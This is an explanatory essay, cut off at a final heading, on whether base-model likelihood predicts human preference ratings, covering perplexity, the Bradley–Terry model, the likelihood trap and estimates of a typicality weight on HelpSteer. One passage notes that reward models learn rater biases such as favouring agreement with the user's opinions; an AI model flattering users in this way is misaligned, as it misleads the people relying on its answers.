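# Base-Model Likelihood and Human Preference Ratings of Text

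## What does it mean to compare a text's probability with people's ratings of it?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it produces a probability for every word that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the words that actually appear gives the probability of a whole sentence or answer. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing, so text that resembles what people usually write tends to get a higher probability than odd text. People rate text by scoring a chatbot's answers for helpfulness or picking the better of two answers. AI companies pay for these judgements in bulk because they train their chatbots on them.

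Researchers can take answers that people have already rated, compute each answer's probability under a language model, and check whether the higher-rated answers are also more probable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Verbalized Sampling* and concluded that raters tend to prefer more probable text, even among equally correct answers, and that this tendency helps explain why chatbots repeat the same few answers. How far to believe either conclusion depends a good deal on what "probable" and "prefer" mean here.

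### How a model scores a text

The scoring model is normally a base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained on text and not yet trained to follow instructions or please raters. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows what such a model writes. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then went on to who governed Florida and what day of the week 2009 began on. This makes it a bad assistant, but it is still a useful gauge of what ordinary text looks like, and scoring doesn't require it to write anything.

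To score a finished response, a researcher feeds in the prompt followed by the response and reads off, at each position, the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. (A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark.) The probability of the whole response is the product of these. Writing x for the prompt and y₁ to y_T for the T tokens of the response y:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

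Multiplying hundreds of probabilities gives an extremely small number, so researchers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-likelihood of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, given the prompt. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat means that one text is about 2.7 times as probable as the other. Log-likelihoods are negative, and values closer to zero mean the text is more probable. Lambert notes that answers sampled from a model vary from one run to the next, while the log-probabilities it assigns to a fixed answer stay the same, apart from small numerical differences.

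Longer responses have more terms in the sum, so researchers often divide by the number of tokens to get the average log-likelihood. Perplexity expresses the same information differently. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. The lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* describe it as a branching factor, roughly the number of next words the model is choosing among at each step, so text with low perplexity is predictable.

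This example uses invented numbers. The prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the two replies are "Canberra." and "The capital is Canberra."

| Reply | Probability of each token | Log-likelihood | Average log-likelihood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra. | 0.2, 0.5 | −2.30 | −1.15 | 3.2 |
| The capital is Canberra. | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 | −2.45 | −0.49 | 1.6 |

The one-word reply has the higher total log-likelihood (its token probabilities multiply to 0.10, against 0.086 for the longer reply). But the longer reply has a clearly higher average per token, because most of its tokens are easy to guess once the sentence is under way. The researcher chooses between total and average before looking at any human ratings, and that choice determines which of these two correct replies counts as "the more probable text".

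Smaller decisions, such as whether to include the prompt, also affect the measurement. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured the predictability of very short stories and at first scored each story without its prompt. The opening tokens of a text are hard to predict without any context indicating its topic, and a short text has few later tokens to bring the average down. A story consisting of the single word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats per token. They fixed this by putting the writing prompt before the story and averaging over only the story's tokens. With this change, stories by one base model averaged 1.9 nats per token under another base model, a perplexity of about 6.8, and the pairs of stories in one of their comparisons differed by 0.4 nats per token on average.

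Researchers use these scores as a stand-in for typicality, or how conventional people find a text. Zhang and colleagues reason that pretraining trains a model to give high probability to a huge amount of human writing, so its scores should reflect what is typical of that writing. The stand-in is reasonable but imperfect, because the model was trained on far more text than any rater has read, and a phrase that is common on the web can be new to the person reading it.

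### How people's judgements become data

Human judgements come in two forms, ratings and preference pairs. A rating scores one response on a scale, commonly from 1 to 5. In Lambert's sample scale, 1 means incorrect or unhelpful and 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a rater preferred. You can also make a preference pair from ratings by taking two rated responses to the same prompt and marking the higher-scored one as preferred.

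Converting separate ratings into preferences loses some information. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score each response on several five-point scales, then compare pairs of the same responses on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option to call them equally good. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated strongly with the direct comparison (0.90). But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

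The data is also noisier than it appears after filtering. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between raters with a statistic on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.49 for the raw comparisons and rose to 0.88 after they removed outlying judgements and pairs on which raters disagreed or tied. Lambert points out that a preferred response only has to beat the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

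The simplest way to compare people's preferences with a model's probabilities is to calculate the agreement rate, the share of preference pairs in which the preferred response is also the more probable one. Random guessing would get 50%. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this ranking accuracy in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They report it for both total likelihood and likelihood adjusted for length, since a preferred response can have a lower total likelihood just because it is longer. A weakness of the agreement rate is that it gives a pair in which one response is barely more probable the same weight as a pair in which one is a hundred times more probable.

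To use the sizes of the differences, most researchers turn to the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response a number, its reward r, and assumes that the log-odds of a rater preferring A to B equal the difference between the two rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose A has a reward of 2.0 and B has a reward of 1.2. The difference is 0.8, so the odds in A's favor are e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1, and the formula predicts that A will win 69% of the time. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102.0 and 101.2 would also give 69%, and equal rewards give 50%. Real people's preferences are less regular than this, but Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

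Typicality enters as one ingredient of the reward. Zhang and colleagues write

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is how well the response really does the job, log π_ref is its log-likelihood under the base model, and ε is noise. The coefficient α is the typicality weight, the amount of reward that raters hand out per nat of extra likelihood. If α is zero, they don't care about likelihood as such. Go back to Canberra, suppose raters find the two replies equally useful, and set α at 0.5. The longer reply is ahead by 0.66 nats on the average, which adds 0.33 to its reward and lifts its chance of winning from 50% to 58%. Scored by the total, it is slightly behind, and its chance drops to 48%. Zhang and colleagues put the weight at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model, when they used average log-likelihood on a set of rated responses known as HelpSteer.

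### What companies do with the judgements

Pretraining produces the base model, which continues text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers so that it replies instead. Preference training uses preference pairs to push the model towards the kind of response raters chose. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the pairs are first used to train a reward model, which is a language model refitted to output a single number. Training adjusts the reward model under the Bradley–Terry formula until the chosen response in each pair tends to score above the rejected one. The reward model can then score new answers that no person has seen, and the chatbot is trained towards the answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves. Both methods penalise the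 chatbot for departing from a fixed earlier version of itself, called the reference policy, which is usually the model produced by SFT. The strength of this penalty is β. Newer methods add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a rater's taste matters much less.

A reward model learns whatever raters favour, including preferences nobody intended to teach it. Lambert lists several known biases in preference data, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user's opinions. A preference for probable text would be another. For example, thousands of jokes could satisfy a request for a joke about coffee. If raters slightly favour the more familiar of two equally funny jokes, the reward model will score familiar jokes slightly higher. Repeatedly training the chatbot to increase that score could turn the raters' slight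 preference into a strong one in the chatbot.

The fear is mode collapse, in which a trained model's outputs concentrate on a few responses where many would be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a chatbot that tells the same coffee joke five times in a row, and they report that direct requests for the name of a US state kept producing answers like California and Texas. The size of α matters because, if it is large enough, better reward models and training algorithms won't restore the variety, since the pull towards sameness comes from the human judgements themselves.

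### Three claims that need separate evidence

It is easy to slide between the following.

1. Likelihood and ratings correlate. Across a set of judged responses, the more probable ones tend to do better.
2. Raters favour likelihood with quality held fixed. Between two equally good responses, they tend to pick the more probable one.
3. This taste causes mode collapse in models that companies train on the raters' choices.

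Likelihood and ratings could be correlated even if raters had no preference for familiar text. Suppose a prompt asks for Australia's capital, one reply says Canberra and another says Sydney, and the base model, trained on a lot of text about Australia, assigns Sydney a lower probability. Raters mark Sydney down because it is wrong, not because it is improbable. Garbled sentences are also both improbable and bad. To show that likelihood itself raises ratings, a study has to hold quality fixed, which requires some way to measure it. Zhang and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt that had equal ratings for correctness. This rules out cases like the Sydney one, but two correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness.

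Showing causation requires still more evidence. Zhang and colleagues argue for it mathematically. They put the reward formula above into the known solution of the RLHF objective and find that any positive α concentrates the trained model's output on responses the reference policy already favoured. The effect strengthens as α grows and weakens as β grows. This derivation gives the direction of the effect, but not how much of the sameness in actual chatbots it explains, because other parts of training may narrow a model too. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two open model families through the stages of training and had an unrelated base model score the stories from each stage. In one family, Zephyr, the stories were 24.9% less surprising per token after SFT than before it, and 24.0% less surprising after DPO than before SFT. Almost all of the change had therefore happened before preference training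 began. In the other family, OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. Predictability is not quite the same as similarity between stories, but the result counts against reading predictable output as a sign of raters' tastes.

The literature already conflates claims about raters' taste with claims about narrowed model output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study of stock names in machine-written stories, credits Zhang and colleagues with identifying "a root cause of mode collapse" and covers how raters' taste leads to narrowed output in a single sentence. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) is more careful. It restates the finding about raters with the condition that the responses be equally correct, and says only that a perfectly estimated reward *can* preserve the bias. In its SFT experiments, some models produced more varied output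 than the data they were trained to imitate, which is evidence against treating collapse as the default.

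## Do ratings keep rising as text becomes more probable?

The typicality weight α is a single number, so using it assumes that raters value each extra nat of likelihood equally, whether it takes text from gibberish to readable prose or from a fresh sentence to a cliché. Experiments from before the chatbot era had already given reason to doubt this strong assumption. They are now mainly of historical interest because their models were far weaker than today's, but they plotted human ratings against likelihood more directly than most later work.

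### The likelihood trap

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) collected human ratings of text from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a base model released in 2019. The researchers gave the model the first 20 words of a news article and had it write exactly 30 more tokens. They picked 100 continuations covering a wide range of log-likelihoods, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Each point on the resulting curve of ratings against likelihood averages five continuations of similar likelihood, so the curve has about 20 points.

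Ratings rose with likelihood for most of the range, peaked at a log-likelihood of −58.09, and then fell. Every continuation was 30 tokens long, so the peak is about −1.94 nats per token, or a perplexity of roughly 7. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues called the fall the likelihood trap.

The experiment's sample texts help explain how ratings changed with likelihood. One prompt complained about a company's phone menu and broke off at "you can still get a live". A continuation with a log-likelihood of −229 was a string of mangled names. Another, at −86, went on about leaving messages and was readable. The continuation at −23 offered a link to a phone number and then copied out the prompt again. A model can easily predict repetition like this because the words are already in the preceding text. So raters may have disliked the most probable texts because they were repetitive, not because they were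 conventional. Stock phrases and copied sentences can both have a high likelihood, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

The position of the peak is also much less certain than a figure with two decimal places implies. When five people rated the same continuations, their agreement on which of two was better was only about 0.20, where 0 is chance. Fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's samples fell beyond the peak overall, but for some prompts nearly half did, so no fixed threshold can be right for every prompt.

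Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues used the curve to build a sampler that favoured texts with a high total likelihood but discarded any beyond the peak. It did worse than every other method they tried, which suggests that likelihood is not a good guide to quality even below the peak. In a follow-up, they paired texts that had the same total log-likelihood but came from different sampling methods. Raters clearly preferred texts sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to equally probable texts drawn straight from the model. (A temperature below 1 makes a model favour its more probable next tokens more strongly at every step.)

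### An explanation from entropy

A biased coin helps explain why ratings might peak at a middling likelihood. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and you flip it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, with a log-probability of about −51. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails has a log-probability of about −67, which makes it about 11 million times less probable. Yet nobody expects to see 100 heads, because there is only one such sequence and an enormous number with about 60 heads. Almost every sequence you see will therefore have a log-probability within a few nats of −67.

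Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, apply this reasoning to language. The information in a text y is its negative log-probability, and the entropy of a distribution q is the average information of texts drawn from it:

I(y) = −log q(y)

H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y), summing over all possible texts

The entropy of the 100 coin flips is about 67 nats. The paradox of the title is that a model trained to give human writing a high probability produces poor writing when asked for its most probable text. Meister and colleagues note that in machine translation the most probable output is often no text at all. Their explanation, the expected information hypothesis, is that a text seems human when its information is close to the entropy of human language. Text is hard to follow if it has much more information than that and dull if it has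 much less.

The researchers tested this on stories and news summaries. A medium-sized GPT-2, further trained on stories written to prompts, wrote the stories, and a model called BART, trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, wrote the summaries. Both models generated text in several ways, from searching for the most probable output to sampling at random. Five people rated each of more than 3,000 texts from 0 to 7, judging stories on fluency and naturalness, and summaries on quality and accuracy.

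For each prompt, they estimated the model's entropy from 100 random samples and marked an interval one standard deviation either side of it. The human-written text and the three machine texts that raters had ranked highest fell inside this interval more often than random samples from the model did (significant at the 1% level). Texts inside the interval also had a higher mean rating than texts outside it (p < 0.001). When they plotted story ratings against information per token, they found the same bend as in the 2020 experiment.

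This is decent evidence against "more probable is always better" and weaker evidence for the hypothesis itself. A small p-value rules out chance but doesn't show that the difference is large. The human-written texts went into the highly rated group regardless of their ratings, although they did come first or tie for first 63% of the time. The models had also trained on this kind of text, so the human examples were likely to fall near the models' entropy anyway. Most importantly, fewer than 5% of the rated texts were less probable than the interval allows. The comparison is therefore almost entirely between texts within the interval and texts that are too probable, and it provides little evidence about texts that are too improbable. Meister and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

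### Fitting a straight line to a curve

A bend in the curve matters for anyone estimating a single coefficient. In this invented example, x is the average log-likelihood of a response and raters follow the rule

rating = 5 − (x + 1)²

so that ratings peak at −1 nat per token.

| Average log-likelihood | −3.0 | −2.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1.00 | 2.75 | 4.00 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 4.75 | 4.00 |

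A researcher who fits a straight line to the ratings of three responses with log-likelihoods of −3, −2.5 and −2 finds that ratings rise by 3 points per nat. Another, with responses at −2, −1.5 and −1, finds a rise of 1 point per nat. With responses at −1.5, −1 and −0.5 the slope is zero, and with responses at −1, −0.5 and 0 ratings fall by 1 point per nat. The slopes differ only because the researchers collected different responses, since the raters and their taste are the same throughout and the data contain no noise.

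Extrapolation also gives wrong ratings. The line through the points at −2, −1.5 and −1 predicts a rating of about 6.1 for a text at 0, but the true rating there is 4, and the scale stops at 5.

The estimate of α in *Verbalized Sampling* applies only to the range of likelihoods that its responses covered. Ordinary chatbot answers are seldom gibberish, and they seldom repeat the prompt until they reach the length limit. If they all lie on the part of the curve where ratings rise with likelihood, α will be positive even if there is a likelihood trap further along. An agreement rate has the same weakness, since it averages over the pairs in the dataset. Neither number justifies assuming that raters would keep favoring more probable text as a chatbot moves towards its most probable answers.

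Researchers also can't use the 2020 peak to tell where a newer dataset lies. A stronger model gives a higher probability to nearly any fluent text, so −1.94 nats per token under GPT-2 corresponds to a different figure under a current model. Distance from the model's entropy on each prompt would be a better measure. Researchers can also check for a bend directly by adding a squared term to the regression or by fitting the upper and lower halves of the range separately.

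### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) did add the squared term, using 28 fairly recent open models from families such as OLMo, Qwen and Gemma. The texts were professional short stories, including some published in *The New Yorker* from 2010 to 2019. At each point in a story, each model scored the author's real next sentence and also wrote its own. A separate reward model, trained on expert writers' preferences, then rated the quality of the passage with each ending.

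In this material, quality tended to rise as text became less probable. The average rank correlation between surprisal (negative log-likelihood) and quality was +0.07 for the authors' sentences and +0.11 for the models'. About a third of the combinations of model and dataset had a significant inverted U, in which quality rose with surprisal to a peak between 1.5 and 2 standard deviations above the mean and then fell.

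These effects are tiny. The squared term explained less than an extra 1% of the variation in quality, and Sui's conclusion that uncertainty "strongly correlates with writing quality" is hard to defend with correlations of 0.07 and 0.11. The design may partly explain the small effects, because the reward model scored passages of 150 to 400 words while surprisal was measured only on the last sentence. No people rated these texts. The reward model stood in for experts, so the ratings include any errors it makes.

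Another result fits the entropy hypothesis poorly. Under base models, the *New Yorker* authors' sentences typically had 2.1 to 2.3 times the surprisal of the model's own. A model's average surprisal at its own samples estimates its entropy, so this admired prose is far above the level where good text should cluster. The most likely explanation is that none of these models had trained specifically on such stories, whereas the GPT-2 in the 2022 experiment had trained on the kind of text used there. The hypothesis concerns the entropy of human language, and a model's entropy is a fair substitute only when the model imitates the writing in question well.

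The relationship also depends on what judges are asked to rate. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers mark individual expressions in human and machine fiction, collecting 8,618 judgements. An expression counted as creative if a writer found it original, sensible by itself and fitting in its context. The study calculated perplexity from counts of word sequences in a huge body of text rather than with a base model, but this measures a similar kind of rarity. An increase of one standard deviation in log perplexity roughly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative. Even so, about 91% of the expressions in the rarest quarter did not count as creative.

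The results were different when the same writers judged whether expressions fitted their context. In text by OLMo-2, an open model, a rise of one standard deviation in an expression's improbability cut the odds that it fitted by about 38%, but there was no detectable effect in human-written text. Rare phrases are more often mistakes when they come from a model than when they come from a good writer. How ratings change with probability therefore depends on who wrote the text and whether raters are judging originality or sense. Raters of chatbot answers mostly want help, so they may favour probable text more than readers of literary fiction do.

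Scientific papers tend to be rated slightly higher when their text is less probable. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) reports that reviewers' ratings of 8,005 conference papers rose with perplexity under every model tried. But the correlation could be as low as 0.03, which is about a tenth of one percent of the variation in ratings. Most of the effect came from high-perplexity papers receiving more extremely positive ratings, so a straight line describes it badly.

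People still seem to dislike the most probable text. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) uses 300 human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of text from different generation methods. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step, came last with a mean of 2.00, while human-written text averaged 3.26. This agrees with the older work, although the paper compares methods and doesn't measure how ratings change with likelihood.

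*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) does not replicate the curve, although it describes a non-linear relation between probability and answer quality on mathematics and common-sense questions. Quality there means correctness, and the procedure marked an answer as correct if its log-probability exceeded a threshold. Accuracy rose with the threshold up to −2.5, levelled off, and dropped once the threshold passed −1.0. Accuracy would drop even if every highly probable answer were right, because a very strict threshold rejects many correct answers and each rejection counts as an error.

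In the 2020 study, people rated individual answers chosen to range from very improbable to very probable. None of these newer studies repeats that design with a current chatbot. The evidence that ratings fall for the most probable text still comes mainly from old models and repetitive text.

### Single texts and whole batches

The relation can also change sign depending on whether one compares single texts or large batches of texts. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, found that in preference-trained models, likelihood and reward rise together across single texts but move in opposite directions across large batches.

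The mathematics is short. Preference training aims at a model π that reweights the reference policy π_ref according to reward, with β as the penalty strength and Z as a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

For a single text, the left side can take a wide range of values, so a text can have both a high reference likelihood and a high reward. Over a large batch of texts sampled from π, however, the average of log π(y) settles near minus the entropy of π, which is a fixed number, just as long runs of coin flips settle near −67. The average reference log-likelihood plus the average reward divided by β is therefore roughly constant, so if one is higher in some batch, the other is lower. With β at 0.1, a batch that is 10 nats more probable on average under the reference model has an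 average reward about 1 point lower.

Two large batches sampled the same way would have nearly identical averages, so Tan and colleagues had to vary the sampling to see the trade-off. They used five sampling methods at five temperatures each and generated 2,000 answers per setting from a version of Llama 2 trained by RLHF to be helpful. Reference likelihood and reward had a rank correlation of +0.38 across single answers, but the correlation between their batch averages was −0.93. Batches from higher temperatures were less probable and scored better.

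Statisticians call a reversal of this kind Simpson's paradox. It takes only six invented texts to produce one:

| | Log-likelihoods | Rewards | Average log-likelihood | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch A | −60, −100, −140 | 4.0, 2.0, 0.0 | −100 | 2.0 |
| Batch B | −70, −110, −150 | 4.5, 2.5, 0.5 | −110 | 2.5 |

Within each batch, the more probable text always has the higher reward. A line fitted to all six texts also slopes upwards. But Batch A, which is more probable on average, has the lower average reward.

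The figure of −0.93 rests on only about 25 settings, because the thousands of batches behind it were resampled from the same answers. The experiment supports the practical trade-off but doesn't directly test the theorem, since the derivation holds for one fixed distribution and changing the temperature changes the distribution that the texts come from. The experiment also measures quality by a reward model's score, with no human ratings.

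Tan and colleagues found an even stronger correlation, −0.97, for a model trained with DPO, but this result deserves less weight. They had no reward model, so they scored each answer by how much more probable it had become during training. Other things being equal, that score falls as the reference likelihood rises, so part of the negative correlation comes from how the score is defined.

The typicality weight α comes from comparing single responses to the same prompt, so it can be positive even if the correlation between batches is negative. This also means that α can't be estimated by comparing chatbots or temperature settings. People could prefer the chatbot whose answers are less probable on average and still tend to pick the more probable of two answers from the same chatbot.

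## How was the typicality weight estimated on HelpSteer?

Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which every response has separate scores for correctness and helpfulness. This let them pair equally correct responses and check whether the more probable response in each pair tended to have the higher helpfulness score.

### The dataset

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset built at the chip maker NVIDIA. The team started with 10,459 prompts, about half from the data-labelling company Scale AI and the rest generated from templates. A 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model wrote four responses to each prompt. About 200 contractors in the United States passed an English test and a training course ending with 35 practice ratings, then scored the responses. Quality checks left 37,120 responses, each with five scores from 0 to 4.

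| Attribute | What raters judged | Mean score | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the response is overall | 2.79 | – |
| Correctness | Whether the facts are right and the response covers everything required | 2.84 | 0.85 |
| Coherence | Whether it is clear, consistent and free of repetition | 3.30 | 0.63 |
| Complexity | How advanced its language is | 1.44 | 0.24 |
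| Verbosity | How wordy it is | 1.53 | 0.26 |

Correctness alone accounts for about 73% of the variation in helpfulness (the unrounded correlation is 0.8525, and its square is 0.727), and adding the other three attributes barely raises that figure. Two responses with equal correctness will therefore usually have similar helpfulness. The typicality weight is estimated from the pairs with equal correctness but different helpfulness.

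NVIDIA's *Announcing HelpSteer* gives an example in which two responses to a question about the world's spiciest chili both named the Carolina Reaper. One added almost nothing else and scored 1 for both correctness and helpfulness. The other explained who bred the pepper, what it was bred from, and how hot it is, and scored 4 for both. The correctness score evidently covers more than factual accuracy. This helps Zhang and colleagues' design, because equal correctness scores also rule out some differences in completeness.

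According to *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the original HelpSteer dataset had one annotator per task, while its successor had three to five. Agreement on helpfulness in the successor was at first only 0.465 out of a possible 1, and it rose to 0.706 after the team worked with the vendor on how annotators read the guidelines. HelpSteer's scores are probably noisy too. Random mistakes in which response is rated higher make the estimated weight too small. If they reversed 10% of pairs, a response that should win 61% of the time would appear to win 59%. Mistakes in the correctness scores are a separate problem, since they let pairs of unequal quality into the comparison.

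The choice of prompts also affects the estimate. Many prompts contained a passage to summarise, rewrite or extract information from, so the average prompt was 2,492 characters long, while the average response was 497. Brainstorming and open-ended generation each made up roughly a tenth of the prompts, so jokes and stories, where people worry most about sameness, can have had little influence on the estimate. A base model also assigns high likelihood to text copied from the prompt, and in an extraction task the user wants the right passage copied.

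### From the reward equation to a regression

Zhang and colleagues start from the reward equation introduced earlier, in which a response's reward is its true quality plus α times its log-likelihood, plus noise. Take two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and subtract one reward from the other:

r_A − r_B = (r_true,A − r_true,B) + α × (log π_ref(A | x) − log π_ref(B | x))

The noise term ε disappears because it depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the left side is the log-odds that raters prefer A. If the correctness score is a good measure of r_true, the first bracket on the right is zero whenever A and B are equally correct, which leaves

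log-odds that A is more helpful = α × Δℓ

where Δℓ is the difference in log-likelihood. Logistic regression then finds the value of α that best fits the recorded outcomes. The outcome is simply which response had the higher helpfulness score, so a pair scored 4 and 1 counts the same as a pair scored 3 and 2.

The researchers found 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness in HelpSteer's training data. They also repeated the analysis on 28,283 pairs of responses to the same prompt, whatever their correctness, and added the difference in correctness as a second predictor. The two chili answers differ by 3 points on correctness, so a pair like that could be included only in this larger analysis. The researchers computed likelihoods separately under two models that had not written the responses, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 Base.

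The equation uses the total log-likelihood, but Δℓ in the regression is the difference in *average* log-likelihood per token. HelpSteer's responses average about 500 characters, or somewhat over 100 tokens. Two 100-token responses that differ by 0.6 nats per token differ by 60 nats in total. A weight of 0.57 per nat of average log-likelihood shifts the log-odds by 0.34, a modest amount. If the weight were 0.57 per nat of total log-likelihood, the shift would be 34, and raters would pick the less probable response less than once in a hundred trillion comparisons. For responses of this length, the HelpSteer estimate is equivalent to about 0.006 per nat of total log-likelihood. Anyone who uses the estimate in the formula for mode collapse must first account for this difference in units.

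### The estimates

| Base model | Pairs | Number of pairs | α | Standard error | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Change in win probability, −1 to +1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 6,874 | 0.569 | 0.073 | 1.42 | +17 points |
| GLM-4.5 | Equal correctness | 6,874 | 0.649 | 0.072 | 1.47 | +19 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All, adjusted for correctness | 28,283 | 0.456 | 0.048 | 1.80 | +28 points |
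| GLM-4.5 | All, adjusted for correctness | 28,283 | 0.489 | 0.048 | 1.83 | +29 points |

All four weights are many standard errors above zero, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. For the matched pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.43 to 0.71 with Llama and 0.51 to 0.79 with GLM. The agreement between the two base models is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both estimates use the same pairs and rater scores, and two large models trained on similar text will tend to assign high probability to the same responses.

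Zhang and colleagues used cluster-robust standard errors, which correct for the dependence between pairs that share a response. Four equally correct responses to a prompt can form six pairs, and one strange response will appear in three of them, so the six outcomes aren't independent. A rough calculation from the table suggests that treating the 6,874 pairs as independent would have given a standard error of about 0.04, a little over half the one they report.

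### How often the more probable response wins

Under Llama, when one of two equally correct responses is ahead by one nat per token, the odds that it is the more helpful one are e^0.569, or about 1.8 to 1, which is a 64% chance. But one nat per token is a very large lead, since each token is then 2.7 times as probable on average. A lead of one standard deviation is closer to what the data contain. Its odds ratio is 1.42, so the response that is ahead has a 1.42 / 2.42, or 59%, chance of being more helpful. Under GLM the chance is just over 59%.

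Zhang and colleagues report "a 17-19 percentage point increase in win probability", which their table shows is the change from one standard deviation behind to one standard deviation ahead. Under Llama, the chance of winning rises from 41% to 59%, so a lead of one standard deviation adds about 9 points to the 50% chance in an even contest. The summary is easy to misread as a rise from 50% to 67% or more, because the same sentence gives the odds ratios per standard deviation.

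Many pairs are closer than that. If the differences in likelihood follow a bell curve, the fitted weights imply that the more probable response wins about 57% of the matched pairs overall. You would hardly notice this tendency in a single comparison, but a company that trains on hundreds of thousands of comparisons could pick it up.

The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses* makes the effect sound far larger, reporting that raters "almost always picked" the answers that the base models ranked as most likely. If "almost always" means 95% of the time for a response that is one standard deviation ahead, the weight would have to be about 4.8, more than eight times the estimate. The contractors also scored each response separately rather than picking between them, and Zhang and colleagues worked out the winners afterwards.

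The Decoder also reports that raters favoured likely answers "regardless of whether those answers were actually correct", which misdescribes the design. Both responses in each matched pair had the same correctness score, so raters were never choosing between a familiar wrong answer and an unfamiliar right one. Across all of HelpSteer, correctness predicts helpfulness better than anything else the raters scored. The article also gives the size of the dataset as 6,874 pairs, which is the size of only the matched subset.

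Some of the exaggeration comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues themselves, who write in a blog post about their work that annotators "consistently prefer familiar, conventional text" over equally valid alternatives. The effect has the same direction with both base models, but a preference that shows up 59% of the time isn't consistent in the ordinary sense.

### How far apart the responses were

There is something odd about the table. Going from the matched pairs to the full set, α falls by a fifth or a quarter, yet the odds ratio rises from about 1.4 to 1.8. The explanation must be that a standard deviation is a different size in the two sets. Zhang and colleagues don't report that size, but anyone can recover it from their table, because the odds ratio per standard deviation equals e^(α × SD). Rearranging gives

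SD = ln(odds ratio) / α

| | Llama 3.1 405B | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal correctness | 0.351 / 0.569 = 0.62 | 0.385 / 0.649 = 0.59 |
| All pairs | 0.588 / 0.456 = 1.29 | 0.604 / 0.489 = 1.24 |

One standard deviation is therefore about 0.6 nats per token in the matched pairs and about 1.3 in the full set. The odds ratios are higher in the full set because the gaps between responses are larger, so they don't indicate a stronger preference for likely text. Under Llama, the full-set weight implies that a response with a lead of 0.62 nats per token wins 57% of the time, slightly less than the 59% from the matched pairs.

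The matched pairs make up about a quarter of the full set, so the remaining pairs must have a spread of about 1.4 nats per token to bring the overall spread up to 1.3. Responses that differ in correctness therefore tend to differ much more in likelihood than matched responses do. Garbled or rambling answers may explain this, since they are likely to be both less correct and much less probable than good ones. If so, Zhang and colleagues were right to adjust for correctness.

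Very short responses could have the same effect. One surprising word can greatly shift an average over five tokens, and a five-token answer is also more likely to be marked down for leaving things out. HelpSteer's responses have a mean length of 497 characters, with a standard deviation of 427. A modest number of extreme averages is enough to inflate a standard deviation. Even 0.6 nats per token seems wide for two answers by one model to one prompt, particularly as Wang and colleagues sampled each token only from the most probable ones that together held 80% of the probability. Averages over 100 or more tokens should vary less than that.

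The researchers may also have standardised the likelihoods differently in the two analyses, in which case the comparison of spreads means little. A plot of the differences in likelihood would settle this, and would also help show whether the relation between likelihood and ratings is curved. If ratings level off as text becomes more probable, we would expect a lower weight over a wider range, but the two sets of pairs differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their weights to count as a test.

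### Ties and missing controls

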